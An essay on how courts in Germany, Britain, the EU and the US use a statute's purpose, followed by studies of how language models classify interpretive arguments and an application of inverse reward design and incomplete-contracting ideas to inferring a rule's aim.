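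Bernd Rüthers made the strongest argument for the subjective side in a 1968 study of German courts under the Nazis. Judges had turned old private-law statutes against Jewish tenants, employees and spouses, often without new legislation, by reading the regime's values into them. Larenz himself had written in support of Nazi legal thinking. A judge who has to show what the original legislators wanted cannot so easily read new values into an old statute. But this argument does not cover the Nazis' own statutes, which a judge loyal to the enacting legislature would have carried out faithfully.

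A German statute bars employers from offering a fixed-term contract without a specific reason to anyone who has "already previously" worked for them. In 2011 the Federal Labour Court decided that this covered only the past three years, because the rule was meant to prevent long chains of temporary contracts and a brief job years ago creates no chain. In 2018 the Constitutional Court rejected this reading. The legislative materials showed that the legislature had deliberately set no such time limit, and judges could not substitute a policy of their own. The court still allowed exceptions if the earlier job was very long ago, very short or of a quite different kind, so the rule's purpose could still limit its scope, but less than under the 2011 decision.

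German judges also have two techniques for openly departing from a rule's words. In a teleological reduction, a court declines to apply a rule to a case that its words cover but its purpose does not. The civil code, for example, generally stops an agent from making a contract with himself on behalf of the person he represents. Courts do not apply this to parents who give a present to a small child and accept it on the child's behalf, since the rule protects people from disloyal agents and the child only gains. Teleological reduction would also let the guide dog into the restaurant. In an analogy, a court can extend a rule to a case outside its words if the legislature did not plan the gap and the case raises the same interests as the cases the words cover.

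So a German court might exclude the parrot, which would probably be allowed under both of the main American theories. In a criminal trial, the court could not extend a rule by analogy against the defendant. The constitution forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not already punishable by law, and courts take this to rule out such analogies. A model trained on German civil judgments would therefore learn a technique that it must not use against criminal defendants.

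### Cloning and the British courts

British courts give purpose a large role but look for it chiefly in the enacted words, as Lord Hodge made plain in his 2022 judgment on citizenship fees. The leading example of how far they can rely on purpose is *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Nobody then expected a human embryo to be created without fertilisation. Scientists later learned to replace the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. The resulting cell can develop like an embryo although no sperm has fertilised it.

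The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed the research, argued that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. That would have left them unregulated, and Parliament would have had to consider the subject again. The trial judge agreed with the Alliance, and the government rushed through a statute that banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

The Court of Appeal then reversed the trial judge. According to the summary in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, it was willing to adopt a "strained" reading if the words could bear it and if it was plainly necessary to give effect to Parliament's intention. The House of Lords reached the same result without straining the words much. Lord Bingham described the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". He thought Parliament had wanted to control live human embryos created outside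 the body, and that the words about fertilisation identified the stage at which protection began, not the only way an embryo could come about.

Lord Bingham explained the limit on relying on purpose with an example that fits the restaurant's notice. An old Act about dogs could cover animals that came to be regarded as dogs only after Parliament passed it, but it could not cover cats.

The same judges may interpret different statutes by different methods. In *Litster v Forth Dry Dock* (1989), the seller of a business dismissed its workers an hour before the transfer. British regulations protected people employed "immediately before" a transfer, so the dismissals complied with the wording but defeated its purpose. The regulations implemented an EU directive, and the House of Lords read extra words into them to protect the workers. Lord Oliver said that he could not have given a purely domestic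 statute the same effect. Brenncke (2017), in *A hybrid methodology for the EU principle of consistent interpretation*, describes the rules behind such cases as European rules that the Court of Justice has set for national judges. To predict how a British court in 1989 would read a statute, a model would therefore also need information about whether the statute implemented an EU directive.

### American textualists and the purposes they still find

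American courts, by contrast, came to rely less on purpose. Textualism gained ground in the 1980s, particularly after Justice Scalia joined the Supreme Court in 1986. James Brudney and Lawrence Baum measured the change in *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?*, which covers more than 660 labour and employment decisions from 1969 to 2024. According to Jotwell, reliance on purpose fell from 84.5% in the 1969–1976 terms to 45.8% in the 2014–2023 terms, and reliance on legislative history fell from 48.5% to 13.9%.

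Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, studied 1,358 opinions from 667 cases on all subjects between January 2006 and June 2022. She found that 23.5% of the opinions cited purpose, falling to 19.5% in the last five terms. The share varied much more among individual justices.

| Justice | Opinions | Purpose | Legislative history | Practical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
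| Kennedy | 76 | 44.7% | 23.7% | 52.6% |
| Kagan | 76 | 42.1% | 26.3% | 38.2% |
| Breyer | 159 | 40.3% | 39.6% | 49.7% |
| Alito | 151 | 19.2% | 15.2% | 45.0% |
| Scalia | 127 | 10.2% | 2.4% | 28.3% |
| Thomas | 202 | 9.4% | 3.5% | 21.8% |

The last column counts arguments that a reading would have good or bad results. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database. Justice Barrett, a textualist, read a computer-crime statute narrowly, partly because the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas replied in dissent that her reading would let a scientist take blueprints for atomic weapons and give them to an unfriendly country. Both arguments work only if Congress would not have wanted those results.

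Krishnakumar studied 499 cases decided between 2006 and 2017 and found that textualist justices used practical reasoning and canons to attribute specific goals to Congress, which she calls "backdoor purposivism". In a later study of 637 cases, she found that all the textualist justices regularly used tools that their theory rejects. The two studies largely use the same cases, so neither independently confirms the other. She warns against putting much weight on exact percentages, and her counts cover only the justices' published reasons, which may not be what persuaded them.

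Judges also take some purposes from legislative history indirectly, by citing earlier opinions that used it. Abbe Gluck's *Legislative history lives on* reports a remark by Judge Gregory Katsas, a textualist on the federal appeals court in Washington, about a prosecution arising from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Katsas wanted to mention that the statute followed the Enron accounting scandal. He cited a Supreme Court opinion that had taken this background from the legislative history, because he did not want a fuss about a conservative judge citing the history himself. Gluck finds that Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Barrett have done much the same. A count of only direct citations to committee reports would miss all of these cases.

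When that prosecution reached the Supreme Court as *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the majority relied on the Enron background to narrow a broadly worded ban on obstructing official proceedings. Justice Barrett, joined in dissent by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, argued for following the broad wording. A model based on the assumption that conservatives follow text and liberals follow purpose would have mispredicted several justices' votes.

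Brudney and Baum found little support for the textualist claim that giving up purpose leaves judges less room for their own politics. In the last two periods they studied, liberal and conservative justices reached results that suited their politics more often in opinions that used ordinary meaning than in other opinions. This weakens the claim that European judges could avoid the law-making they are accused of by reading more literally. It does not show that textualism causes partisan results, because the cases come from one politically charged field and justices may choose ordinary meaning when it helps them.

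### *Loper Bright* and the decisions since

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had often accepted an agency's view of what a statute was for. The Supreme Court held that judges must use their independent judgment about what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view, and Congress can expressly give an agency some discretion. The case concerned a government requirement that herring boats pay for the observers they carried, but the Court did not decide whether the fisheries statute allowed it.

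After *Loper Bright*, older opinions in the training data can mislead a model. Many upheld an agency's reading because it was permissible, not because the judges thought it the best one. The decision left the results of those cases standing as precedents, so a model should treat them as good law on the particular rule but poor evidence of how judges interpret statutes.

The Supreme Court's decisions of 2026 have not changed this much. In *FS Credit Opportunities v. Saba Capital*, the Court held by 6 to 3 that private investors could not sue under a section of the Investment Company Act. Justice Barrett found nothing in the law's "text or structure" to authorise such suits, in a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Investment Company Act Of 1940 Does Not Create* (2026). The justices also argued about legislative history, but Federal Tax Procedure's *On Legislative History*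 (2026) describes the exchange as adding nothing meaningful to the debate. When the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, three conservative justices wanted clear words from Congress for so large a power, and three liberals relied on ordinary interpretation. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, noted that neither group's opinion discussed the statute's legislative history. However, Adam White, in *Does legislative history have a judicial future?*, thinks that it may, for the first time in a long while.

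### The cloned embryo in four courts

Suppose each legal system had Britain's 1990 definition of an embryo, and a regulator claimed authority over a laboratory that was cloning embryos. The British answer below comes from a court decision, and the others are estimates based on each court's usual method.

| Court | Does the definition cover a cloned embryo? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Yes | Parliament wanted control of live embryos outside the body, and fertilisation marks a stage |
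| EU Court of Justice | Very probably | The aim is broad protection, and a narrow reading would leave a gap in it |
| German courts | Probably | The legislature did not foresee cloning, and the words can just about bear the wider meaning |
| US Supreme Court | Probably not | An ordinary reader would take "where fertilisation is complete" as a condition |

Some evidence supports the estimates. In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the Court of Justice interpreted "human embryos" in a directive on patents broadly because the directive aimed to protect human dignity. It included eggs that scientists had cloned instead of fertilised. The directive did not define the phrase, so the British wording would have been a harder test. Under Germany's embryo statute, also from 1990, an embryo is "already" the fertilised egg, and German lawyers have disagreed about whether the word leaves room for other kinds.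 In the United States, a 1996 restriction on research funding lists cloning among the ways an embryo can come about. A textualist could cite it as proof that legislators know how to include cloning when they want to.

The first three courts reach the same result for different reasons, which matter when the facts change. If prosecutors charged the scientist with a crime, a German court could not go beyond the possible meaning of the words and might well acquit her. The Lords read the British Act broadly even though they knew it carried criminal penalties. In the United States, the result could also depend on the date, because before 2024 a court that found the definition ambiguous might have accepted the regulator's reading, which would have covered the cloned embryo.

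Courts in every legal system would probably agree on another clause of the British Act. It prohibited any licence to replace the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo", and the Pro-Life Alliance argued, as a fallback, that this banned the new technique. The Lords disagreed because the technique replaces the nucleus of an egg. A textualist would need no other reason. A purposivist could add that Parliament had not considered the technique and so had not decided to ban it. We therefore couldn't tell from a model's answer on that clause which court's method it had learned.

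## How well models identify arguments from purpose in court opinions

A model that learns from court opinions needs to identify which ones rely on purpose. Otherwise it may treat a German civil judgment and an opinion by Justice Thomas as using the same method of interpretation. Researchers have tested whether models can classify whole opinions, paragraphs and single sentences by the judges' method.

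GPT-4 did poorly in an early test, *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023). Four law students sorted paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions into three groups. "Formal" paragraphs applied rules mechanically, "grand" ones considered what would make sense in light of social and economic conditions, and the rest did not interpret a statute. GPT-4, working from a written description, had trouble even with the easier question of whether a paragraph interpreted a statute. It found 89% of the paragraphs that did, but only 43% of the paragraphs it picked out actually interpreted one. A much smaller model, already trained on legal texts, did far better after further training on the students' labels.

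### Text or purpose in Supreme Court opinions

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models without any special training on a harder version of the task. Its benchmark, LePhilBench, contains 489 US Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025. Each case has exactly one majority opinion and one dissent, so they give opposite answers to the same legal question. *Arlington* does not qualify because two justices wrote separate dissents.

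In the first task, a model reads the opinions and answers fourteen questions about each one. The ninth is whether legal interpretation should "follow the text or the purpose behind it", and the possible answers are text, purpose, or hard to say. Other questions cover topics such as precedent, deference to government, and the role of morality in law. Three people with legal training answered the same questions for 220 opinions from 110 of the cases, and each spent more than an hour per case.

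Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, since there were only three answers to choose from. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The annotators' kappa was 0.474, which researchers usually call moderate.

The question about text against purpose was one of the easier ones, among the five on which the trained annotators agreed most (76.4% to 81.2% of the time). On those five questions, the models agreed with individual annotators 75.3% to 78.9% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. For most models, the most common disagreement was that the model answered "hard to say" when the annotator chose a side.

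The conditions favoured the models, though. Every model agreed with the annotators more when it saw the majority opinion and the dissent together, which is how the annotators read them. An opinion is easier to recognise as purposive when the reader can also see another justice accuse its author of ignoring the text. The models may also have recognised some opinions from their training data. The instructions told them to ignore a justice's reputation, but a model that recognised an opinion by Justice Thomas and answered "text" from memory would usually be right, because he seldom argues from purpose.

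Labeling each opinion only by its dominant method also leaves out much of its reasoning. An opinion that uses what Krishnakumar calls "backdoor purposivism", in which a textualist justice attributes a goal to Congress while officially following the words, would probably be labeled as text. A single label is reasonable for comparing justices, but a developer looking for material on the purposes of statutes would want those passages too.

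### Predicting how a justice will answer

In the second task, a model predicts a justice's answer to the legal question in a case. The model gets the facts, the question and a numerical profile of the justice, but not the justice's name. To build the profile, another run of the same model answers questions about the justice's earlier opinions, scores each answer −1 or +1, and averages the scores for each question. For example, a justice who relied mainly on text in eight earlier opinions and on purpose in two would score −0.6 on the question of text versus purpose.

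Without a profile, accuracy is always 50%. Each case appears twice, once for the author of the majority opinion and once for the dissenter, and the model gets the same input both times, so its answer is right for one justice and wrong for the other. With a profile, average accuracy rose by 11.74 points to 61.74%. The gain ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6-Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Without a profile, the models' answers matched the majority opinion in 90.88% of cases. Always giving the more common answer, "yes" or "no", would have matched it in only 57.27%. Zheng and colleagues think the models were mostly remembering the results. Good legal reasoning might account for some of the matches, but the justices were divided in every case, so an independent reader would be very unlikely to side with the majority that often.

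The profile partly corrected the models' tendency to give the majority's answer. Accuracy for dissenters rose from 9.12% to 40.55%, while accuracy for majority authors fell by about 8 percentage points. The models were therefore using the profile, because a meaningless one would have changed some answers without raising overall accuracy. But they still gave the majority's answer for about six in ten dissenters. A law firm that asked such a model how a sceptical judge would see its case might get a summary of what most judges had already decided.

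The gain of about 12 points came from the whole profile, and attitudes to purpose are only one part of it. When the researchers supplied one question at a time, thirteen of the fourteen improved the predictions, including the one on text versus purpose. Another question asks whether the justice's reasoning is conservative or liberal. Without it, the gain was still 10.14 points, so the models were not relying on it alone. However, several of the remaining questions, such as whether the law should treat groups differently to correct disadvantages, also divide American conservatives from liberals. A model could predict many votes from these without considering the purpose of any statute.

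### Finding the sentence that argues from purpose

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* sets a more precise task, using 28 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A model must first find a sentence where the court says what a provision means. It then decides whether each nearby sentence supports that reading and, if so, which of the German methods of interpretation it uses. The study scored each step separately, so a mistake at one step did not affect the next.

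The scores use F1, which combines the share of the sentences a model picks that are correct with the share of all correct sentences that it picks. The maximum is 100, and doing badly on either share lowers the score sharply. Four models each used two sets of instructions, one written by an expert and one revised by an automatic method. Averaged over seven yes-or-no tasks, the eight results ranged from 70.4 to 79.2. The automatic method did not reliably improve on the expert's instructions, so better wording alone probably would not raise the scores much.

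| Method | What the supporting sentence relies on | Average F1 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The meaning of the words | 82.9 | 78.1–89.2 |
| Objective-teleological | The purpose as it appears from today's law and its principles | 70.9 | 62.7–77.8 |
| Historical | What the legislature that passed the law wanted | 70.2 | 62.0–84.7 |
| Systematic | The provision's place among other provisions | 58.4 | 47.1–70.8 |

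The second and third rows both concern what a law is for, in the senses Larenz distinguished. An argument that a rule still serves the aim recorded in a 1956 parliamentary paper counts as historical, so a model that labels it objective-teleological loses marks even though it has identified an argument from purpose.

The test contained 30 sentences that argued from objective purpose. The models found between 16 and 21 of them, and at least three quarters of the sentences they flagged were correct. They tended to miss arguments that ran over several sentences. Suppose a court writes, in three sentences, that the park rule protects people on foot, that they cannot hear a bicycle coming up behind them, and that the rule therefore covers bicycles. All three sentences belong to the argument from purpose, but only the first mentions an aim. Grammatical arguments are easier to spot because they often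 contain the word "wording", although the models also flagged sentences that used the word without making a grammatical argument.

The scores would be lower on complete decisions, because a quarter of the test sentences were arguments from purpose, far more than in ordinary judgments. In one of the better results, a model found 20 of the 30 arguments from purpose and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 other sentences. If only one candidate sentence in 20 were an argument from purpose, the same error rates would produce about 25 false positives for every 20 correct finds. The tests did not include the most capable commercial models, which might do better.

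### Formalism in two Czech courts

Scholars have often accused judges in Central and Eastern Europe of formalism, usually blaming habits formed under communism. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* illustrates formalism with the example of a lawyer who files an appeal a day after a 15-day deadline because he was in hospital. A formalistic judge would dismiss the appeal because the statute contains no exception. Another judge might accept it after considering the purpose of the deadline and whether dismissal would be fair.

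To test the accusation, the researchers had law students label eight types of argument in 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions of the Czech Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court. The researchers classed arguments from wording, the legal system, earlier cases and scholarly writing as formalistic, and those from history, principles, purpose and practical consequences as non-formalistic. The students also judged each decision as a whole, because one decisive appeal to principle can outweigh many routine citations.

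The researchers then trained several models on these labels and reported their balanced F1, which averages the score for finding something with the score for recognising that it is absent. The best results were 82.6 for detecting paragraphs that contained an argument, 77.5 for naming its type, and 83.8 for classifying whole decisions as formalistic or not. For arguments from purpose, the model that was best at naming types scored 76.7. This is the average of 55.1 for finding the arguments and 98.2 for recognising their absence, which was easy because only 315 paragraphs contained one. A program that never reported an argument from purpose would score about 49 overall. The model was also small and dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

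In the best system for classifying whole decisions, one model discarded paragraphs without arguments, a second named the types of argument in the rest, and a simple program labeled the decision formalistic or non-formalistic, mainly from how often each type appeared. The system's score rose from 83.8 to 91.7 when the researchers gave the program human labels instead, so misread arguments seem to account for only about half of the system's shortfall from a perfect score. Frequent appeals to principle were the strongest sign of a non-formalistic decision, and appeals to purpose were another. The test covered only 29 decisions, so a few lucky results could have changed these scores noticeably.

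The human labels alone are evidence against the usual claim that Czech judges stick closely to the text, though not against every charge of formalism. Arguments from wording made up 5.7% of all arguments, while principles and purpose together made up 32.3%. Earlier cases were the most common source, at 37.4%. The figure for wording is low partly because merely citing a provision did not count. The students still judged 64% of the Supreme Court's decisions formalistic, compared with 50% of the Supreme Administrative Court's.

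In all these studies, a judge had already written the argument down. Justice Breyer wrote in his *Arlington* dissent that paying experts would help to give disabled children a good education. A model can classify that passage correctly without being able to work out the aim from the statute or knowing whether Breyer was right about it. LePhilBench instructs models to judge only the reasoning expressed in the opinion. Testing whether a model can find a purpose that no court has stated would require a different method, such as giving it a new statute before any court has interpreted it and comparing its answers in disputed cases with those of experienced lawyers.

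### Human disagreement and the highest possible score

These benchmarks take their correct answers from people, and people often disagree about which method an argument uses. After weeks of training, the students who worked with Thalken reached an agreement of only 0.63 on a scale similar to kappa. In the Czech study, agreement on arguments from purpose was 0.63 in the first part and 0.65 in the second. It was about 0.95 for citations of earlier cases and about 0.2 for arguments from practical consequences. More examples and clearer instructions helped only a little with the hardest types of argument. The researchers concluded that the concepts themselves were unclear and that most disagreements had good reasons on both sides.

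When people label the same opinion differently, a model cannot match all of them, so their disagreement limits its score. But that limit is higher than the rate at which they agree with one another. Suppose three lawyers label 100 opinions, are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. Each pair of lawyers agrees on 80 opinions on average. A model that always gave the majority's answer would agree with each lawyer on 90 on average, because it would match two of the three whenever they split.

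By the same calculation, the best possible score on LePhilBench's text–purpose question is between 84% and 91%. The models' scores of 75% to 79% are therefore close to what another annotator would achieve, but not to that maximum. The maximum would be hard for a real model to reach, because a model cannot reliably predict which answer three particular annotators will favor.

Disagreement among annotators can also be useful. Every model in LePhilBench answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split, and most often when all three had given different answers. Developers could train a model to predict how lawyers would divide, so that it could report that an argument is clearly purposive or that a third of lawyers would classify it differently. They would need to keep every annotator's label, as Zheng and colleagues did, not just the final one.

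One doctoral student in law labelled every sentence in the German benchmark, so it cannot show how much room for improvement remains. A model that scored 100 would match all his labels, but a second lawyer might disagree about where an argument from purpose begins and ends.

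## Whether a rule's text is evidence of the outcome its authors wanted

No court has yet explained a new statute, and its committee report may be useless or missing, so readers have to infer its purpose from its words. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a precise version of this reasoning for robots. It proposes that a robot should treat the objective its designer wrote down as evidence of what she wanted, rather than as the goal itself.

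### A robot that meets lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes a scoring formula, called a reward function, that gives points for reaching the target and takes some away for crossing grass. She has in mind only places made up of dirt, grass and targets, so if the robot comes across lava, her formula gives the lava an arbitrary score. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

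Inverse reward design compares Alice's formula with others she could have written. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same routes in the places she had in mind, because those places had no lava. Her choice is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. It is good evidence that she dislikes grass, because a formula that favoured grass would have produced the wrong routes. The robot should trust her formula about grass and be careful on any new terrain.

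The mathematics starts from the assumption that a designer is more likely to write an objective the better it works, by her own standards, in the situations she foresaw:

**P(s | t, M) = exp(β · V(s, t, M)) / Z(t, M)**

- *t* is the true objective, which the designer knows only implicitly. It is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of steps on grass.
- *s* is the stated objective, another list of weights.
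- *M* is the set of situations the designer had in mind.
- *V(s, t, M)* is how good the robot's behaviour would be on average, judged by *t*, if it pursued *s* in *M*.
- *β* is how skilled the designer is at choosing. At 0 she picks an objective at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one.
- *Z(t, M)* is the total of exp(β · V) over every objective she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

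This is the likelihood, the probability of the statement given the aim. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the probability of the aim given the statement:

**P(t | s, M) ∝ P(s | t, M) · P(t)**

Here *P(t)* is the prior, or how probable each aim seemed before anyone read the statement. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the reader scales the results to add up to 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps called Lavaland, counting how often a robot's route crossed lava. The designer wrote her objective for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but about 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In one version, two sensors had always agreed about the terrain, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target. A robot that followed the objective literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The robot that inferred what the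 designer wanted went to the target on which both sensors agreed, because a formula based on either sensor would have worked equally well on the designer's maps.

The inferring robot crossed lava less often than the literal one, even in a harder version where its sensors gave only raw numbers and had no category for lava. All the methods did much worse when the designer scored the output of software that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target. These experiments tested the robot's caution more than the assumption about designers, since the researchers chose the stated objectives themselves or drew them at random instead of having engineers write them.

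### A house that bans shoes

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a flat has a no-shoes rule to keep the floor clean. Its participants knew the aim. Suppose instead that a guest sees only a notice saying "No shoes". She thinks the host wants either clean floors or quiet, each equally likely, and chose from three possible notices. The table shows how well each notice would serve each aim, from 0 to 1, and what follows if β is 5.

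| Notice | Worth for clean floors | Worth for quiet | Chance that a host who wants clean floors writes it | Chance that a host who wants quiet writes it | Chance that the aim is clean floors, given the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shoes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| Nothing dirty on the feet | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| No loud footwear | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 2% |

For a host who wants clean floors, exp(5 × 0.9) is about 90, and the three notices together total about 241, so the likelihood of "No shoes" is 90/241, or 0.37. For a host who wants quiet, it is 90/243, also 0.37. The guest started out thinking the two goals were equally likely, and reading "No shoes" doesn't change that. Either of the other notices would have made her nearly certain which goal the host had.

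Suppose the notice has a second line that sets a higher fine for muddy shoes. A host who wants clean floors might add that line with probability 0.8, and one who wants quiet with probability 0.2. The probability that the host wants clean floors rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

| Guest | Do the words forbid it? | Chance that it defeats the aim, first line only | Chance that it defeats the aim, both lines |
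|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy bare feet | No | 50% | 80% |
| New hard-soled shoes | Yes | 50% | 20% |

A model would have good reason to accuse the barefoot guest of getting round the rule if it had both lines, but not if it had only the first. The new shoes probably do no harm that the host cares about, but they still break the rule. Whether to excuse them is part of the old dispute over whether a rule's text or its purpose should prevail. The calculation estimates the host's aim but doesn't settle that dispute.

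Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, combined several stated objectives in the same way, by multiplying their likelihoods. They recruited 30 people online to write scoring formulas for five grid maps, and ran a second study with a robot arm. Across the two studies, writing a separate formula for each setting took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one formula for all of them. Combining the separate formulas also produced behaviour that was 69.8% closer to the best possible in new settings. The advantage was greatest when each map contained only some of the relevant features. That is encouraging for statutes, since most sections deal with one narrow matter.

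The multiplication assumes that the designer based each formula only on the true objective. But drafters refer to the first section when they write the second, and they copy existing text. If the host copied both lines of the notice from a neighbour's door, the fine for mud is evidence of what the neighbour wanted.

### The reader's lists of aims and wordings

The answer depends heavily on which wordings the guest thinks of. If it had never occurred to the host to write "No loud footwear", a host who wanted quiet would have had no better option than "No shoes". A host who wanted clean floors could still have written "Nothing dirty on the feet", and probably would have. Based on the first line alone, the chance that the host wants quiet is then 72%, although the notice has not changed.

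Leaving the true aim off the list does more damage. Perhaps the host's family thinks it rude to wear shoes indoors. If "No shoes" is worth 1.0 for that aim and the other notices 0.1 each, and all three aims start out equally likely, the custom becomes the most likely aim, at 57%. A guest who had left it off her list would have given it a probability of zero, which no further evidence could have raised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior covers something close to the true objective. A language model could at least propose aims and alternative wordings for a statute, which the robot in Lavaland could not. But its list would come from its training data, so it would tend to omit an unusual aim for just the statutes where the reader needs it.

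A rule's wording also depends on how its drafters expect it to be read. In the formula, *V* depends on what the designer thinks the robot will do with the objective. A drafter who expects judges to read literally will write out the exceptions, while one who expects them to follow the rule's purpose, as the Senate committee in *Holy Trinity* did, may leave them out. So a missing exception is stronger evidence that the drafters wanted none in a statute from a textualist period than in one from the 1960s.

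### When the rule has several authors

Inverse reward design assumes one designer with one objective, and sceptics about statutory purpose deny that a statute has either. The method can represent several authors by giving each a weight. Suppose the notice might also come from two flatmates with an equal say, one who wants clean floors and one who wants quiet. Averaged over the pair, "No shoes" is worth 0.9 and the other notices 0.65 and 0.6. The pair would write "No shoes" with probability 0.66, against 0.37 for either kind of host alone. If the three possible sources were equally likely beforehand, the pair becomes the most likely at 47%, so a wording that is no individual author's first choice is evidence of a compromise.

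If the two hosts would add the fine for mud with 50% probability, there is an 89% chance that muddy feet offend at least one of them and a 58% chance that hard-soled shoes do. The guest who assumed a single host estimated a 20% chance that the shoes would offend.

This repair requires the reader to know how much weight each author's aims carried, as well as the aims themselves. Two flatmates with unequal say might have written the same notice, and for 60 legislators a huge number of different weightings would fit the same statute, so the reader cannot identify the right one from the text alone.

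Most legislators also vote on a draft that somebody else wrote. Suppose the draft is a notice that reads "Nothing dirty on the feet" and the alternative is no notice, which is worth 0 to everyone. A member who wants quiet still gains 0.3 from the draft and votes for it 82% of the time, compared with 99% for a member who wants clean floors. A yes vote therefore raises the chance that the voter wants clean floors only from 50% to 55%, whereas the chance that the drafter wants clean floors, given the wording, is 97%. On this model, a statute's wording is much better evidence of what its drafters wanted than of what the majority wanted.

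In an extreme case from 2023, the 35-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an act, and one councillor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from his 49-word prompt (Rabanos and Spaić 2026, *The Death of the Legal Author*). His prompt is evidence of his aim, and the votes are evidence that his colleagues preferred the act to no act. The details of its wording are hardly evidence of either. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that people can create law without any intention behind the text and can still interpret it. They may be right, but an interpreter of such an act is constructing a purpose, because there is little intention behind the text to infer.

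### Gaps that the authors left on purpose

Alice left out lava because she had not thought of it. Legislators can leave things out for other reasons, and what a reader can infer from an omission depends on the reason. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows a list of such reasons from economists who study contracts, and argues that most of them also apply to the objectives people write for AI systems. The reasons apply fairly well to statutes too.

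| Why the text leaves something out | Example | What a reader can infer about the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Cloned embryos in the 1990 Act | Nothing |
| Covering it would cost too much effort | An unusual kind of home in a subsidy law | Little, except that the authors thought it rare |
| Nobody could check it or prove it | Noise in the restaurant's notice about dogs | Nothing about whether the authors mind noise |
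| Somebody else will decide later | "Reasonable" fees | The authors wanted a decision based on the facts |
| One side wanted it out | Rented homes in the insulation law | The authors accepted the result |

The third reason is that a contract may leave out an outcome its writers want because rewarding it would harm their other goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on paying teachers. A school that wants high test scores and can measure them easily may still pay a fixed salary, because a bonus for scores would draw teachers away from work that is harder to measure. A reader who inferred from the contract that the school doesn't care about scores would be wrong.

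If the last reason explains the omission, the robot's caution is the wrong response. Somebody thought of rented homes and bargained to keep them out, so the rule's authors foresaw this case, and the method trusts the stated text in cases they foresaw. But the text looks the same whether an omission was a bargain or an oversight, so a reader needs earlier drafts or other records to tell which.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more interested in how people deal with gaps in contracts than in where the gaps come from. They imagine an employer who pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker knows that courts will enforce the contract's implied terms and that other people will blame her or refuse to hire her if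 she ignores them. The employer knows this too, so he can safely write a short contract. Some parties leave a gap deliberately because a court will know more when the problem arises.

Programming the robot to protect vases would not help much. If the boxes it carries hold medical equipment for injured patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a human worker's ability to predict what her community would condemn, and that they cannot get this ability from the stated objective alone.

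This seems to describe how a guest decides about muddy feet better than Bayes' rule does. She wipes them because practically every host objects to mud, whatever the notice is for. For a court, though, the source of the objection matters. A host can scold a muddy guest without relying on the notice, but a tax authority cannot demand money because the public disapproves of a scheme unless it shows that the statute covers the scheme. Courts are also freer to add terms to contracts than to statutes. Parties who dislike an implied term can usually exclude it from their next contract, whereas a legislature has to pass another law. Easterbrook objects to judges filling statutory gaps at all.

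### The cost of caution

When the possible aims conflict, a reader can look for conduct that satisfies all of them. The guest can take off her shoes and wipe her feet. The robot in Lavaland similarly sampled possible true objectives and chose the route whose lowest score across them was highest.

Planning for the worst can rule out good options when no course of action satisfies everyone. A guest might arrive with a clean plaster cast on one foot that thumps on the floorboards. The single-host calculation with both lines of the notice gives an 80% chance that the host would not mind, but a reader who plans for the worst turns her away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. A tax adviser who reasoned like this would advise clients against every deduction whose purpose was in any doubt, including those the legislature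 hoped people would use.

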